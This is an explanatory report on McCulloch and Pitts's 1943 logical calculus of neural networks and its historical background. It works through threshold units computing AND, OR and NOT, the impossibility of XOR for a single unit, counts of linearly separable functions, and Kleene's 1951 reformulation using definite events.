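# McCulloch and Pitts (1943): threshold networks, finite state machines and the origin of neural-symbolic integration

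## The 1943 paper and the ideas needed to follow it

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts set out to describe networks of nerve cells with the formulas of logic. McCulloch was an American psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Pitts was a largely self-taught logician of about twenty. They started from the fact that a nerve cell, or neuron, either fires (sends an impulse) or stays silent, just as a statement is either true or false. They let the statement "this neuron fires now" stand for the neuron's activity, and used propositional logic to work out how the activity of one neuron depends on that of others. Propositional logic is the study of how the truth of a compound statement depends on the truth of its parts. For example, "it is raining and it is cold" is true exactly when both halves are true. McCulloch and Pitts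 wanted to find the formulas that describe a given network, and to find a network that behaves as a given formula requires. They also had a larger ambition, mostly McCulloch's, to explain how a brain could reason and know things.

The paper matters here because others built on it. In 1951 the American logician Stephen Kleene reworked the theory and connected its networks to finite state machines. A finite state machine is a device with finitely many states whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. A turnstile is an example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. The construction later reappeared in neural-symbolic integration, research on systems that represent, use or extract symbolic knowledge with neural networks. For example, a program might turn the rule "if the alarm rings and the door is open, call the guard" into one artificial neuron with two inputs.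 Writers in several fields have since credited McCulloch and Pitts with more than they proved. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, gives a common example, the belief that they showed their networks to be as powerful as any digital computer.

### The authors and Rashevsky's group

McCulloch (1898–1969) wanted a logic of the mind before he had a theory of the nervous system. He took degrees in philosophy and psychology, then went to medical school to learn how brains work. In his lecture *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (1960), he recalled that in 1923 he had begun to look for the smallest possible mental event, which he named the "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not. It happened only if its cause had happened, so its occurrence implied something about the past, and it "proposed" this to later psychons. Psychons could also combine into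 the equivalents of more complicated statements about their causes. In 1929 it struck him that neural impulses might be these events, since an impulse also either occurs or does not, and impulses from several neurons converge on the next one. As Piccinini points out, the only evidence for this early work is a few passages in essays McCulloch wrote decades later, and the dates he gives do not always agree.

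From 1934 McCulloch worked at Yale with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne on the connections between areas of the brain's surface. As Abraham (2002) describes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, they put strychnine, which excites nerve tissue, on one small area and recorded electrical spikes elsewhere. Sometimes strychnine on area A produced spikes in area B but not the reverse, from which they concluded that the connection ran one way. McCulloch spent years drawing something close to a wiring diagram, but his attempts to write a logic for it kept failing at loops, chains of connections that return to the neuron they started from. He wanted to include loops because activity circulating in them might explain epilepsy, pain that continues after a limb is amputated, and the early stages of memory. But if A excites B and B excites A, the firing of A seems to be among its own causes.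 McCulloch lacked the mathematics to handle this, and in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* he put the difficulty down to having had no notion of delay at the time.

Pitts (1923–1969) knew the mathematics. He left home at about fifteen, attended lectures at the University of Chicago without ever enrolling, and studied logic there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose notation he and McCulloch later adopted. Many of the stories about him come from his friend Jerome Lettvin, then a medical student, and warrant some caution. In one telling, which Abraham quotes, the twelve-year-old Pitts spent three days in a public library reading *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. In *Warren and Walter*, Lettvin says it was a week.

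At Chicago, Pitts joined the group around Nicolas Rashevsky, a Ukrainian-born physicist who wanted a mathematical biology that would relate to experimental biology as mathematical physics does to experimental physics. Rashevsky published equations for simple networks of nerve fibres in 1936 and again in a 1938 book. He accepted that a single impulse is all-or-none, but he measured the frequency of impulses along a fibre. Because this frequency varies smoothly, he used differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. Two variables, *e* and *i*, stood for the exciting and inhibiting effects of incoming fibres. He proposed different arrangements of fibres as mechanisms for conditioned reflexes and for telling a larger stimulus from a smaller one.

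His colleague Alston Householder then asked what steady level of activity a network reaches under constant stimulation, and studied especially networks with loops. Pitts took up this problem and generalised it in three papers of 1942 and 1943. He worked out when a network reaches a steady state and whether that state is stable. To simplify the mathematics, he assumed that an impulse takes the same time to pass along every fibre in a circuit, and used that time as his unit. He also posed the "inverse network problem" of constructing a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time, if one exists. Piccinini reports that Pitts solved a special case.

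The 1943 paper was not the first mathematics of neural networks, although reference works still present it that way. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *Pitts, Walter Harry, Jr*, list it as "the first mathematical model of a neural network". On Piccinini's account, McCulloch and Pitts added logic and the precise notion of computation that the British mathematician Alan Turing had introduced in 1936. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, agrees that applying mathematics to physiology was not new by then, and says the novelty was in equating the operations of reason with those of two-valued neurons. Using logic to describe a network of on-off elements also had a precedent outside biology. Abraham notes that the engineer Claude Shannon showed in 1938 that propositional logic describes electrical switching circuits. McCulloch and Pitts reached their result independently.

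They met after McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago in September 1941 and began attending Rashevsky's seminar. Piccinini dates the start of their collaboration to around the end of that year, Abraham to early 1942. They worked together for about two years, and Pitts and Lettvin lived with the McCulloch family for part of that time. McCulloch always said that Pitts did the technical work. The idea of using logic probably came from McCulloch, because nobody in Rashevsky's group, including Pitts, had described neurons in logical terms before he arrived. Lettvin thought that Pitts had come to see the brain as a logical machine on his own, but Piccinini found no other evidence for this. Lettvin also wrote, wrongly, that neither man knew of Turing's paper, although McCulloch and Pitts discuss Turing's machines by name. Their paper came out in December 1943 in Rashevsky's own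 journal, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*.

### A firing as a proposition

McCulloch and Pitts numbered the neurons of a network and wrote Nᵢ(t) for the statement that neuron i fires at time t. For example, N₂(7) states that neuron 2 fires at time 7, which is either true or false. Time is discrete and advances in equal steps. Each step is one synaptic delay, the interval between the arrival of impulses at a neuron and the neuron's own impulse. McCulloch and Pitts put this delay at more than half a millisecond.

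The connections between neurons then become connections between statements. Suppose that neuron 3 fires only when impulses from neurons 1 and 2 reach it together. Its behaviour is

N₃(t) ↔ N₁(t−1) AND N₂(t−1)

where the double arrow means "if and only if". Neuron 3 fires at a given step exactly when neurons 1 and 2 both fired one step earlier. If neuron 1 fires at steps 4 and 5 and neuron 2 only at step 5, neuron 3 fires at step 6 and at no other time. With different connections the AND might be an OR, or one of the statements might have a NOT in front of it.

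Including the time in each statement also resolves McCulloch's old puzzle about loops. A neuron that excites itself strongly enough, and has no other input, obeys N₁(t) ↔ N₁(t−1). Its firing at step 8 depends on its firing at step 7, which is a different event described by a different statement, so no firing causes itself.

McCulloch and Pitts made two claims about neurons and propositions without clearly distinguishing them. The first is that a proposition can represent a neuron's activity, as N₂(7) represents an impulse to someone studying the network. The second, which goes back to the psychon, is that a neuron's response is "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus", so that the impulse itself carries a message about its cause. The theorems depend only on the first claim. The second has met with serious objections, and it bears on whether neural-symbolic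 work can be said to have begun in 1943.

The word "calculus" in the title slightly overstates what the paper contains. Piccinini recounts that the logician Frederic Fitch, who reviewed the paper, observed that it contains no logical calculus in the usual sense. Such a calculus needs rules for deriving one formula from another. McCulloch and Pitts gave rules for forming expressions and a method for matching expressions with networks, but no deductive system of their own.

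### The five assumptions

To make this translation work, McCulloch and Pitts had to treat neurons as much simpler than they are. They listed five physical assumptions, and their survey of the physiology shows how much they believed each one.

| Assumption, in plain words | Its standing for McCulloch and Pitts |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires fully or not at all. | Accepted law |
| A neuron fires when a fixed number of its exciting synapses are active at nearly the same moment. Its earlier activity and the position of the synapses make no difference. | False of real neurons, whose readiness to fire changes after each impulse |
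| The delay at synapses is the only delay that counts. | A fair approximation, since slow fibres are usually short and long fibres usually fast |
| One active inhibiting synapse is enough to stop a neuron from firing. | Undecided by experiment |
| The structure of the network never changes. | False, because learning changes it |

A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. "At nearly the same moment" meant less than a quarter of a millisecond apart.

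McCulloch and Pitts knew that the fixed number of synapses was a simplification. They wrote that a neuron cannot respond during the first part of its own impulse, that its excitability then returns and sometimes overshoots, and that frequent activity lowers it. They also wrote that experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron completely or only makes it harder to excite, and that they would assume a complete block and prove the difference immaterial. Piccinini counts this assumption among those they admitted to be false, but they treated the question as unsettled. In this report, absolute inhibition means the rule that a single active inhibitory input stops a unit from firing, whatever its other inputs.

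The list of assumptions has no separate entry for a common clock, but the formulas require one. If the neurons were not synchronized, "one step earlier" would mean different things in different parts of the network. Piccinini treats synchrony as part of the assumption about delays and connects it with the equal conduction times in Pitts's earlier papers. This assumption let McCulloch and Pitts drop differential equations, because a logical formula can describe the whole transition once activity comes in separate steps, each depending on the one before.

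These simplifications reduce the neuron to something close to what later writers call a threshold unit, which outputs 1 (fires) when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, for example, the unit fires only if both inputs are active. In the 1943 version, the weight of an input is the number of synapses that one neuron makes on another, so it is always a positive whole number. Inhibition is not part of the sum, and an active inhibitory input prevents the unit from firing whatever the sum is. (McCulloch and Pitts required the sum to exceed the threshold, which for whole numbers only shifts the threshold by one.) A McCulloch-Pitts network is a finite set of threshold units with fixed connections, all updated together at discrete time steps.

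McCulloch and Pitts built on assumptions they knew to be false, partly because of Rashevsky's teaching. He argued that physicists had learned about gases by treating molecules as billiard balls, and that biologists too should begin with idealised systems and refine them later. McCulloch later said that the formal neurons were "deliberately as impoverished as possible". The paper also contains a more specific argument, which depends on the idea of input-output behaviour. A system's input-output behaviour is the outputs it gives for each sequence of inputs, regardless of how it is built inside. A turnstile with a ratchet and one with a microchip have the same input-output behaviour if the same coins and pushes lock and unlock both.

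McCulloch and Pitts argued that one can replace a network of more realistic neurons with a network of their simple ones that gives the same results, though perhaps after a longer delay. A network that learns, for instance, can be replaced with one that has fixed connections and some added loops. They called such substitutes "fictitious" and wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They took real learning to be a physical change that survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma. The argument therefore supports conclusions about what a network does, but not about how a brain does it. Everything that later writers took from the paper concerns input-output behaviour, so the paper's false assumptions about neurons matter little for their work.

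### The two problems

One problem McCulloch and Pitts posed was to calculate what a given network does. The network's inputs are the neurons that receive nothing from the others. For each remaining neuron, the task is to find a formula that gives when it fires in terms of the inputs alone, using an effective method, which is a mechanical procedure that is sure to finish. Suppose three neurons are in a row, where each impulse of neuron 1 makes neuron 2 fire and each impulse of neuron 2 makes neuron 3 fire. The connections give N₃(t) ↔ N₂(t−1) and N₂(t) ↔ N₁(t−1). Substituting the second formula into the first gives the solution, N₃(t) ↔ N₁(t−2), which means that neuron 3 repeats the input two steps late.

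The other problem is the reverse, finding a network that has a specified behaviour. If a unit must repeat an input two steps late, the row of three neurons just described is one solution. McCulloch and Pitts showed that any behaviour that one network can produce can also be produced by an unlimited number of differently connected networks. Some behaviours are impossible for any network, such as firing at step 5 because of an input that will arrive at step 9. The problem therefore includes determining which specifications some network can meet, and McCulloch and Pitts allowed the network extra time steps to meet them.

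Rashevsky's group had worked on earlier versions of both questions. Householder had looked for general laws that give a network's activity from the properties of its fibres, and the backward problem is a new form of Pitts's inverse network problem. The earlier theories described levels of excitation and rates of firing, whereas McCulloch and Pitts required an answer to be a formula that determines whether each neuron fires at each time step.

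McCulloch and Pitts treated networks without loops separately from networks with loops because the two differ in how long an input can affect them. In a network without loops, the length of the longest chain of connections limits how many steps the effect can last. A turnstile has to remember a coin until somebody pushes, however long that takes, and a network of fixed size can do that only if activity keeps going round a loop.

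## How one threshold unit computes a logical connective

The behaviour of a whole network depends on what each unit can do in a single time step. In modern notation, a threshold unit with inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ (each 0 or 1), weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and threshold θ fires at time t+1 exactly when

w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t) ≥ θ

The weights and the threshold can be any real numbers. An input with a positive weight excites the unit, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. An input or output of 1 means "true", and 0 means "false". The unit computes a logical connective if its threshold is above the weighted sum of the inputs for every row of the truth table that should give 0, and no higher than the sum for any row that should give 1.

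### AND, OR and negation

When both weights are 1, the sum is just the number of active inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | AND (θ = 2) | OR (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For AND, the unit has to fire at a sum of 2 but not at 1, so any threshold above 1 and up to 2 works. For OR, it has to fire at 1 but not at 0. With n inputs of weight 1, a threshold of θ = n gives AND, because the sum reaches n only if every input is active. A threshold of θ = 1 gives OR, because one active input is enough. In between, θ = k makes the unit fire when at least k inputs are active. For example, three inputs and θ = 2 give a majority vote.

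Negation needs a negative weight. Rojas (1996) points out in *Neural Networks* that units without inhibition can compute only functions in which switching on another input never turns the output off. This is because an extra active input can never lower the sum in such units. In a unit with weights 1 and −1, switching on the input with weight −1 lowers the sum.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ AND NOT x₂ (θ = 1) | IF x₂ THEN x₁ (θ = 0) |
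|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A unit that computes plain NOT has one input, with weight −1. The sum is 0 when the input is silent and −1 when it is active. The unit must fire only when the input is silent, so θ = 0.

| x | −x | NOT x (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

One unit can also compute an AND of several statements, some of them negated, such as "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃". Kvasnička and Pospíchal, in *70th anniversary of publication*, give each plain input a weight of 1 and each negated input a weight of −1, and set the threshold to the number of plain inputs. The sum reaches the threshold only if every plain input is active and every negated one is inactive. The conditions of a rule in a logic program have this form, so a single unit can check them.

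### Counting synapses

In the 1943 rule, weights are numbers of synapses and inhibition is absolute. To describe such a neuron with a formula, McCulloch and Pitts listed the sets of exciting neurons that have enough synapses between them. Suppose that neuron 5 needs two active synapses. Neuron 1 makes two on it, neurons 2 and 3 make one each, and neuron 4 inhibits it. Then neuron 1 alone is enough, and so are neurons 2 and 3 together:

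N₅(t) ↔ [N₁(t−1) OR (N₂(t−1) AND N₃(t−1))] AND NOT N₄(t−1)

In a threshold unit's formula, AND joins the inputs in each set sufficient to fire the unit, OR joins the sets, and each inhibiting neuron adds an "and not". Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, draws a similar unit that fires when at least two of three inputs are active and neither of two others is. The unit computes this in one time step, although its formula contains several ANDs and ORs.

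Whole numbers of parallel connections can replace any positive fractional weights. Rojas gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.7. Multiplying all four numbers by ten gives weights of 2, 4 and 3 and a threshold of 7 without changing the unit's behavior, so the unit can use two, four and three parallel connections instead.

The drawings in the 1943 paper show no weights or thresholds, which can puzzle a modern reader. Piccinini explains that a neuron in these drawings fires when it receives two excitatory contacts and no inhibitory one. A line that ends in a dot excites, and one that ends in a hoop inhibits. One axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's impulses) may supply both excitatory contacts. The two-contact rule fits the physiology that McCulloch and Pitts reported, since they knew of no case in which a single synapse had made a neuron fire. Under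 this rule, the paper's four basic elements work as follows.

| What the receiving neuron does | Contacts from neuron 1 | Contacts from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats neuron 1 one step later | Two excitatory | None |
| 1 OR 2 | Two excitatory | Two excitatory |
| 1 AND 2 | One excitatory | One excitatory |
| 1 AND NOT 2 | Two excitatory | Inhibitory |

In the 1943 paper, the threshold is always 2, and each input makes one contact with the unit for AND and two for OR. The modern version keeps the weights at 1 and changes the threshold instead. For OR, weights of 2 with a threshold of 2 give the same behaviour as weights of 1 with a threshold of 1.

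### The missing NOT

McCulloch and Pitts had no element for plain NOT because they required every threshold to be positive. NOT has to fire when its input is inactive, but with no active input the count is 0, which is below any positive threshold, so the neuron stays silent. An inhibitory input does not help, since inhibition can only prevent a firing that something else would have caused. In Kleene's words, firing "can only be propagated but not originated". McCulloch and Pitts therefore used "and not", where another neuron provides the excitation. The same restriction limits which composite formulas a network can realise.

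Kleene instead used a unit's silence as the answer. A unit that repeats x one step later is silent exactly when x was silent one step before, so an observer who knows the convention can read its silence as "not x". Another unit cannot use this silence as a signal, because silence does not excite it.

A constantly active input solves the problem, because if x₁ in "x₁ and not x₂" is always 1, the unit computes "not x₂". The constant input has weight 1, the other input has weight −1 and the threshold is 1, so the unit fires when 1 − x₂ ≥ 1. This is equivalent to −x₂ ≥ 0, the condition for the modern NOT, which has a threshold of 0. Rojas describes how any threshold θ can likewise be replaced with 0 by adding an input that is always 1 and has weight −θ. This extra weight is now called a bias.

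A 1943 network needs a source for the constant signal. The signal can come from outside the network or from a loop that an input has started. McCulloch and Pitts remark that such a loop can replace a neuron that becomes spontaneously active and stays active.

Later accounts often say that a "McCulloch-Pitts neuron" can compute NOT, without mentioning any of this. Rojas keeps absolute inhibition but allows a threshold of 0, so his unit computes NOT by itself. It also computes NOR, which is true when both inputs are false. Kvasnička and Pospíchal also use one unit with threshold 0 for NOT, but they subtract inhibition from the sum. The course notes *Building Logic from Neurons* give the unit an inhibitory input and a bias. These units all work, but they differ from the 1943 neuron.

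### Absolute and weighted inhibition

A unit with negative weights can always reproduce the effect of absolute inhibition. Let W be the sum of the positive weights, and suppose that W and θ are whole numbers with W at least θ. If each inhibitory input has the weight −(W − θ + 1), a single active one brings the sum down to θ − 1 even when every excitatory input is active, so the unit does not fire. For "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃", W is 2 and θ is 1, so x₃ needs a weight of −2. With a weight of −1, the unit would still fire when all three inputs were active.

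The reverse does not hold for a single unit. McCulloch and Pitts give an example equivalent to a unit with two excitatory inputs, a and b, of weight 1, an inhibitory input, c, of weight −1, and a threshold of 1. Either a or b is enough to fire the unit when c is silent, but both are needed when c is active.

No single unit with absolute inhibition behaves like this. If c inhibits the unit, the unit can never fire while c is active, even when a and b are also active. If c does not inhibit it, nothing stops the unit from firing when a and c are active and b is silent.

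Three units with absolute inhibition can do it in two steps. The first computes "a or b" unless c inhibits it, the second computes "a and b" with no input from c, and the third fires if either of them does. Rojas uses the same arrangement for any threshold m. One unit has threshold m and the inhibitory input, a second has threshold m + 1 and no inhibitory input, and an OR unit combines their outputs.

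McCulloch and Pitts proved the two kinds of inhibition equivalent in the sense that a network using one can be replaced by a network using the other, though the replacement may need extra units and steps. Kvasnička and Pospíchal write that subtractive inhibition "gives the same results", which is true of networks but not of individual units.

### Exclusive or

Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. No threshold unit can compute it. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. Each row of the truth table then sets a condition on these three numbers.

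| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row. The proof also covers units with absolute inhibition, because a weighted unit can compute the same functions.

The proof has a geometric counterpart, in which the four input combinations are the corners of a square. The equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = θ is a straight line, and the unit fires for corners on the line or on one side of it. For AND, the line separates (1, 1) from the other three corners. For XOR, it would have to separate one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other pair, which no straight line can do. Functions for which a suitable line exists are called linearly separable. With three inputs, the corners form a cube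 and a plane replaces the line.

McCulloch and Pitts do not discuss XOR, but three of their basic units can compute it. XOR is the same as "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)". Unit A computes the first bracket and unit B the second, each with weight 1 on the plain input, weight −1 on the negated input, and threshold 1. Unit C computes the OR of their outputs, with weight 1 on each and threshold 1.

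| x₁(t) | x₂(t) | A(t+1) | B(t+1) | C(t+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B form one layer and C the next, so the output comes two steps after the inputs. Kvasnička and Pospíchal also describe a circuit with only two units, an AND unit and an output unit. The output unit has threshold 1 and receives x₁ and x₂ directly, each with weight 1, and the AND unit's output with weight −2. If both inputs are active, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output unit does not fire.

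In a McCulloch-Pitts network this works only if the inputs stay the same for two steps, since the AND unit's signal arrives one step later than the direct inputs. Replacing the direct connections with an OR unit fixes the timing but brings the network back to three units.

### How many functions one unit can compute

Two inputs have four combinations, and a logical function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. A threshold unit can compute 14 of them. Two are constant (always 0 or always 1), and four depend on one input (x₁, x₂ and their negations). The other eight are AND and OR with each input either plain or negated. A unit cannot compute XOR or its opposite, which is true when the two inputs agree. To compute the opposite, a unit would need θ ≤ 0, w₁ < θ, w₂ < θ and w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ. The first three conditions make w₁ + w₂ smaller than 2θ, which is at most θ, so the fourth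 fails.

Three inputs have eight combinations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 functions. According to Rojas, one unit can compute 104 of them. Removing negative weights makes this count possible to check by hand. If an input x has a negative weight w, we can replace x with its negation 1 − x, w with −w and the threshold θ with θ − w. This does not change the unit's output, because wx = w − w(1 − x). A unit without negative weights can therefore compute any function that a unit with them can, once the right inputs are negated.

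A single threshold unit without negative weights can compute two constant functions, one function of one input (x itself), two functions of two inputs (AND and OR) and nine functions of three inputs, counting only functions that depend on all their inputs.

| Function | Weights | θ | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| At least two | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| At least one | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
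| x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two functions have three versions each because any of the inputs can play the part of x₁. It remains to choose which inputs the function depends on and which of those to negate. There are three ways to choose one input and three ways to choose two, and each chosen input doubles the number of functions. The total is

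2 + (3 × 1 × 2) + (3 × 2 × 4) + (1 × 9 × 8) = 2 + 6 + 24 + 72 = 104

The entry *Number of N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of exactly n variables* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the same values of 2, 1, 2 and 9, followed by 96 for four inputs. The same method then shows that one unit can compute 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, which is also Rojas's figure. The computable share falls from 88 per cent with two inputs to 41 per cent with three and under 3 per cent with four.

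Under the 1943 rule, a neuron with two inputs can compute only seven functions: the constant 0, x₁, x₂, x₁ AND x₂, x₁ OR x₂, x₁ AND NOT x₂, and x₂ AND NOT x₁. These are the ones among the 14 threshold functions that give 0 when both inputs are silent. The rule excludes the other seven only because it requires a positive threshold.

With three inputs, absolute inhibition also limits which functions a neuron can compute. For every function except the constant 0, one chooses which inputs excite the neuron and how they combine, and each remaining input either inhibits it or has no effect. Counting the constant 0, then the functions with one, two and three exciting inputs, gives 1 + (3 × 1 × 4) + (3 × 2 × 2) + 9 = 34 functions. Weighted units can compute 52 functions that give 0 when all three inputs are silent, so absolute inhibition rules out 18 of them.

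McCulloch later wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that real neurons "are not restricted to threshold logic" and might compute any logical function of their inputs.

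## Networks without loops

An input to a loop-free network can affect a unit for only a limited number of steps, so a finite formula can describe when the unit fires. McCulloch and Pitts's Theorems I to III concern which formulas describe loop-free networks, and Theorems IV to VI concern what happens when neurons follow somewhat different rules.

### Temporal propositional expressions

McCulloch and Pitts called the formulas they needed temporal propositional expressions. The simplest is a statement that a unit fires at time t, such as N₁(t). There are four ways to make new expressions from existing ones:

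- move an expression one step into the past, so that N₁(t) becomes N₁(t−1);
- join two expressions with OR;
- join two expressions with AND;
- join two expressions with AND NOT.

Nothing else is a temporal propositional expression. [N₁(t−1) OR N₂(t−1)] AND NOT N₃(t−4) qualifies. "NOT N₁(t−1)" on its own does not, because NOT may appear only after AND. "Unit 1 has fired at some time in the past" does not qualify either, because it would need an OR over past steps with no fixed limit, and each expression reaches back only a fixed number of steps.

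### From a network to an expression

By Theorem I, every non-input unit in a loop-free network has a temporal propositional expression that contains only inputs and is true exactly when the unit fires. The proof constructs this expression by starting with the unit's firing condition in terms of the units that connect directly to it. Each non-input unit in the condition is then replaced with its own firing condition, shifted back one time step, until only inputs remain.

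Suppose that units 1, 2 and 3 are inputs, and that

N₄(t) ↔ N₂(t−1) OR N₃(t−1)

N₅(t) ↔ N₄(t−1) AND NOT N₁(t−1)

Replacing N₄(t−1) in the second line gives

N₅(t) ↔ [N₂(t−2) OR N₃(t−2)] AND NOT N₁(t−1)

To stop unit 5, input 1 has to fire one step later than input 2 or 3, because the signal from input 2 or 3 takes a longer route.

Each replacement goes one connection further back, so without loops every chain of replacements ends at an input. With a loop, the method may never finish. If unit 2 excites itself and also receives input 1, then N₂(t) ↔ N₁(t−1) OR N₂(t−1). Replacing N₂(t−1) gives N₁(t−1) OR N₁(t−2) OR N₂(t−2), which still contains a term for unit 2, and so does the result of every further replacement.

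McCulloch and Pitts defined the "order" of a network as the smallest number of neurons whose removal leaves it without loops. They regarded the order as an index of how complex the network's behaviour is. The networks in Theorem I have order zero.

### From an expression to a network

Theorem II is the converse. For every temporal propositional expression, there is a loop-free network with a unit that fires when the expression is true, possibly after a fixed delay. The proof uses the paper's four basic elements. One repeats a signal one step later, and the others compute OR, AND and AND NOT. These match the four ways of making expressions, so one can build the network from the innermost brackets outwards.

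Timing is difficult because every unit takes one step. In "x₁ or (x₂ and not x₃)", all three statements refer to the same moment. The unit for the bracket produces its output one step later, so x₁ has to pass through a repeating unit to reach the OR unit at the same time. The OR unit then produces its output two steps after the inputs.

Suppose that the network for one part of an expression produces its output m steps late and the network for the other part n steps late. McCulloch and Pitts delay the first output by another n steps and the second by another m, so that both are m + n steps late. The unit that combines them adds one more step. This method is simple to prove correct but uses more delay than necessary, because delaying the faster output to match the slower one would be enough. Rojas points out that designers of any computer with clocked elements have to line up signals in the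 same way.

An expression is "realizable in the narrow sense" if some unit fires at exactly the time the expression specifies, and "realizable in the extended sense" if the unit fires a fixed number of steps later. The theorems use the extended sense. McCulloch and Pitts said that sharper theorems were possible but would depend on the exact law of excitation, which physiologists had not settled. They considered the weaker theorems good enough wherever the total time impulses take to cross the network is not crucial.

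The proof gives a practical method for building circuits to a given specification. According to Piccinini, this method was the main part of the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann used when he described the design of digital computers in 1945. The method is now part of logic design, the branch of computer engineering that deals with digital circuits.

### Which formulas qualify

A network's designer often starts with a formula that contains other connectives, such as "if … then" or a plain NOT. Under Theorem III, such a formula can be rewritten as a temporal propositional expression exactly when it is false if all its elementary statements are false.

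| Formula | Value when x₁ and x₂ are both false | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | False | Yes |
| Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ | False | Yes |
| Not x₁ | True | No |
| If x₁ then x₂ | True | No |
| x₁ if and only if x₂ | True | No |

A formula that fails the test cannot be rewritten, because joining two false expressions with OR, AND or AND NOT gives another false expression. Any expression built this way is therefore false when all its elementary statements are false.

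To show that every other formula can be rewritten, McCulloch and Pitts put it in disjunctive normal form, an OR of terms that are each an AND of plain or negated statements. One way is to write a term for each row of the truth table in which the formula is true. If the formula is false when all its statements are false, every term contains at least one plain statement. A term such as "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃" can then become "x₁ and not (x₂ or x₃)", which uses only the permitted connectives. This doesn't work for a term made up entirely of negated statements, because it has no plain statement to put before the "and not".

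A 1943 neuron cannot fire without excitation, so a network without loops cannot compute a function that is true when all its inputs are false. Adding neurons does not help, because once the inputs have all been silent for long enough, nothing excites any neuron in the network. This rules out exactly half of all logical functions, since every function has a partner that differs from it only when all inputs are false. Of the sixteen functions of two inputs, eight remain. A single 1943 neuron can compute seven of these, and the eighth, exclusive or, takes several neurons.

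The restriction disappears if thresholds can be zero. Rojas allows this and proves that two layers of units can compute any logical function of n inputs. His network has one unit for each truth-table row where the function is 1, and an OR unit that combines their outputs.

### Kleene's version with tables

In his 1951 memorandum, Kleene restated these results without the special notation. He recorded a network's recent inputs in a table of 0s and 1s, with one column for each input and one row for each time step. For k inputs over the last l steps, the table has kl entries, so there are 2^(kl) possible tables. A condition on the inputs during this period can be defined as the set of tables for which it is true. Kleene called such a condition a "definite event" of length l.

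A definite event is a set of tables, so there are 2^(2^(kl)) definite events. With two inputs and three steps, there are 64 tables and 2⁶⁴ events, or about 18 billion billion. An event is "positive" if it can occur only when at least one input fires during the period, which means that its set leaves out the table containing only 0s. This is the same condition as in Theorem III, and half of the events meet it.

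Kleene proved that for every positive definite event there is a network with a unit that fires two steps after the period ends if and only if the event occurred. He credited McCulloch and Pitts with the theorem, except for the limit of two steps. His construction uses the disjunctive normal form directly. For example, suppose there is one input, x, and the event is that x fired exactly once in the last three steps. Three of the eight possible tables meet this condition, and each needs one AND unit.

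| x(t−2) | x(t−1) | x(t) | What the AND unit checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | x(t−2) and not x(t−1) and not x(t) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x(t−1) and not x(t−2) and not x(t) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x(t) and not x(t−2) and not x(t−1) |

Two repeating units in series carry the earlier values of x forward, so at time t the input and these two units together hold the whole table. All three AND units receive these values at once. If the values match one of the event's tables, the AND unit for that table fires at t+1 and an OR unit fires at t+2. The network has six units. Every table in a positive event contains at least one 1, so every AND unit has at least one excitatory input.

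Some events need a delay of more than one step. With a delay of one step, a single unit would have to compute the result directly from the inputs at time t, and no single unit can compute exclusive or.

The construction always works, but it can use far more units than necessary. Kleene considers an event with two inputs and three steps that occurs if input 2 fired one step ago, or if it fired two steps ago and is silent now. This is true of 40 of the 64 tables, so the construction requires 40 AND units, four repeating units and an OR unit. A network built from the short description needs only four units: two repeating units, one AND NOT unit and one OR unit. Kleene also shows how to start from an AND of ORs, with one OR for each table that does not meet the condition, or 24 in this example.

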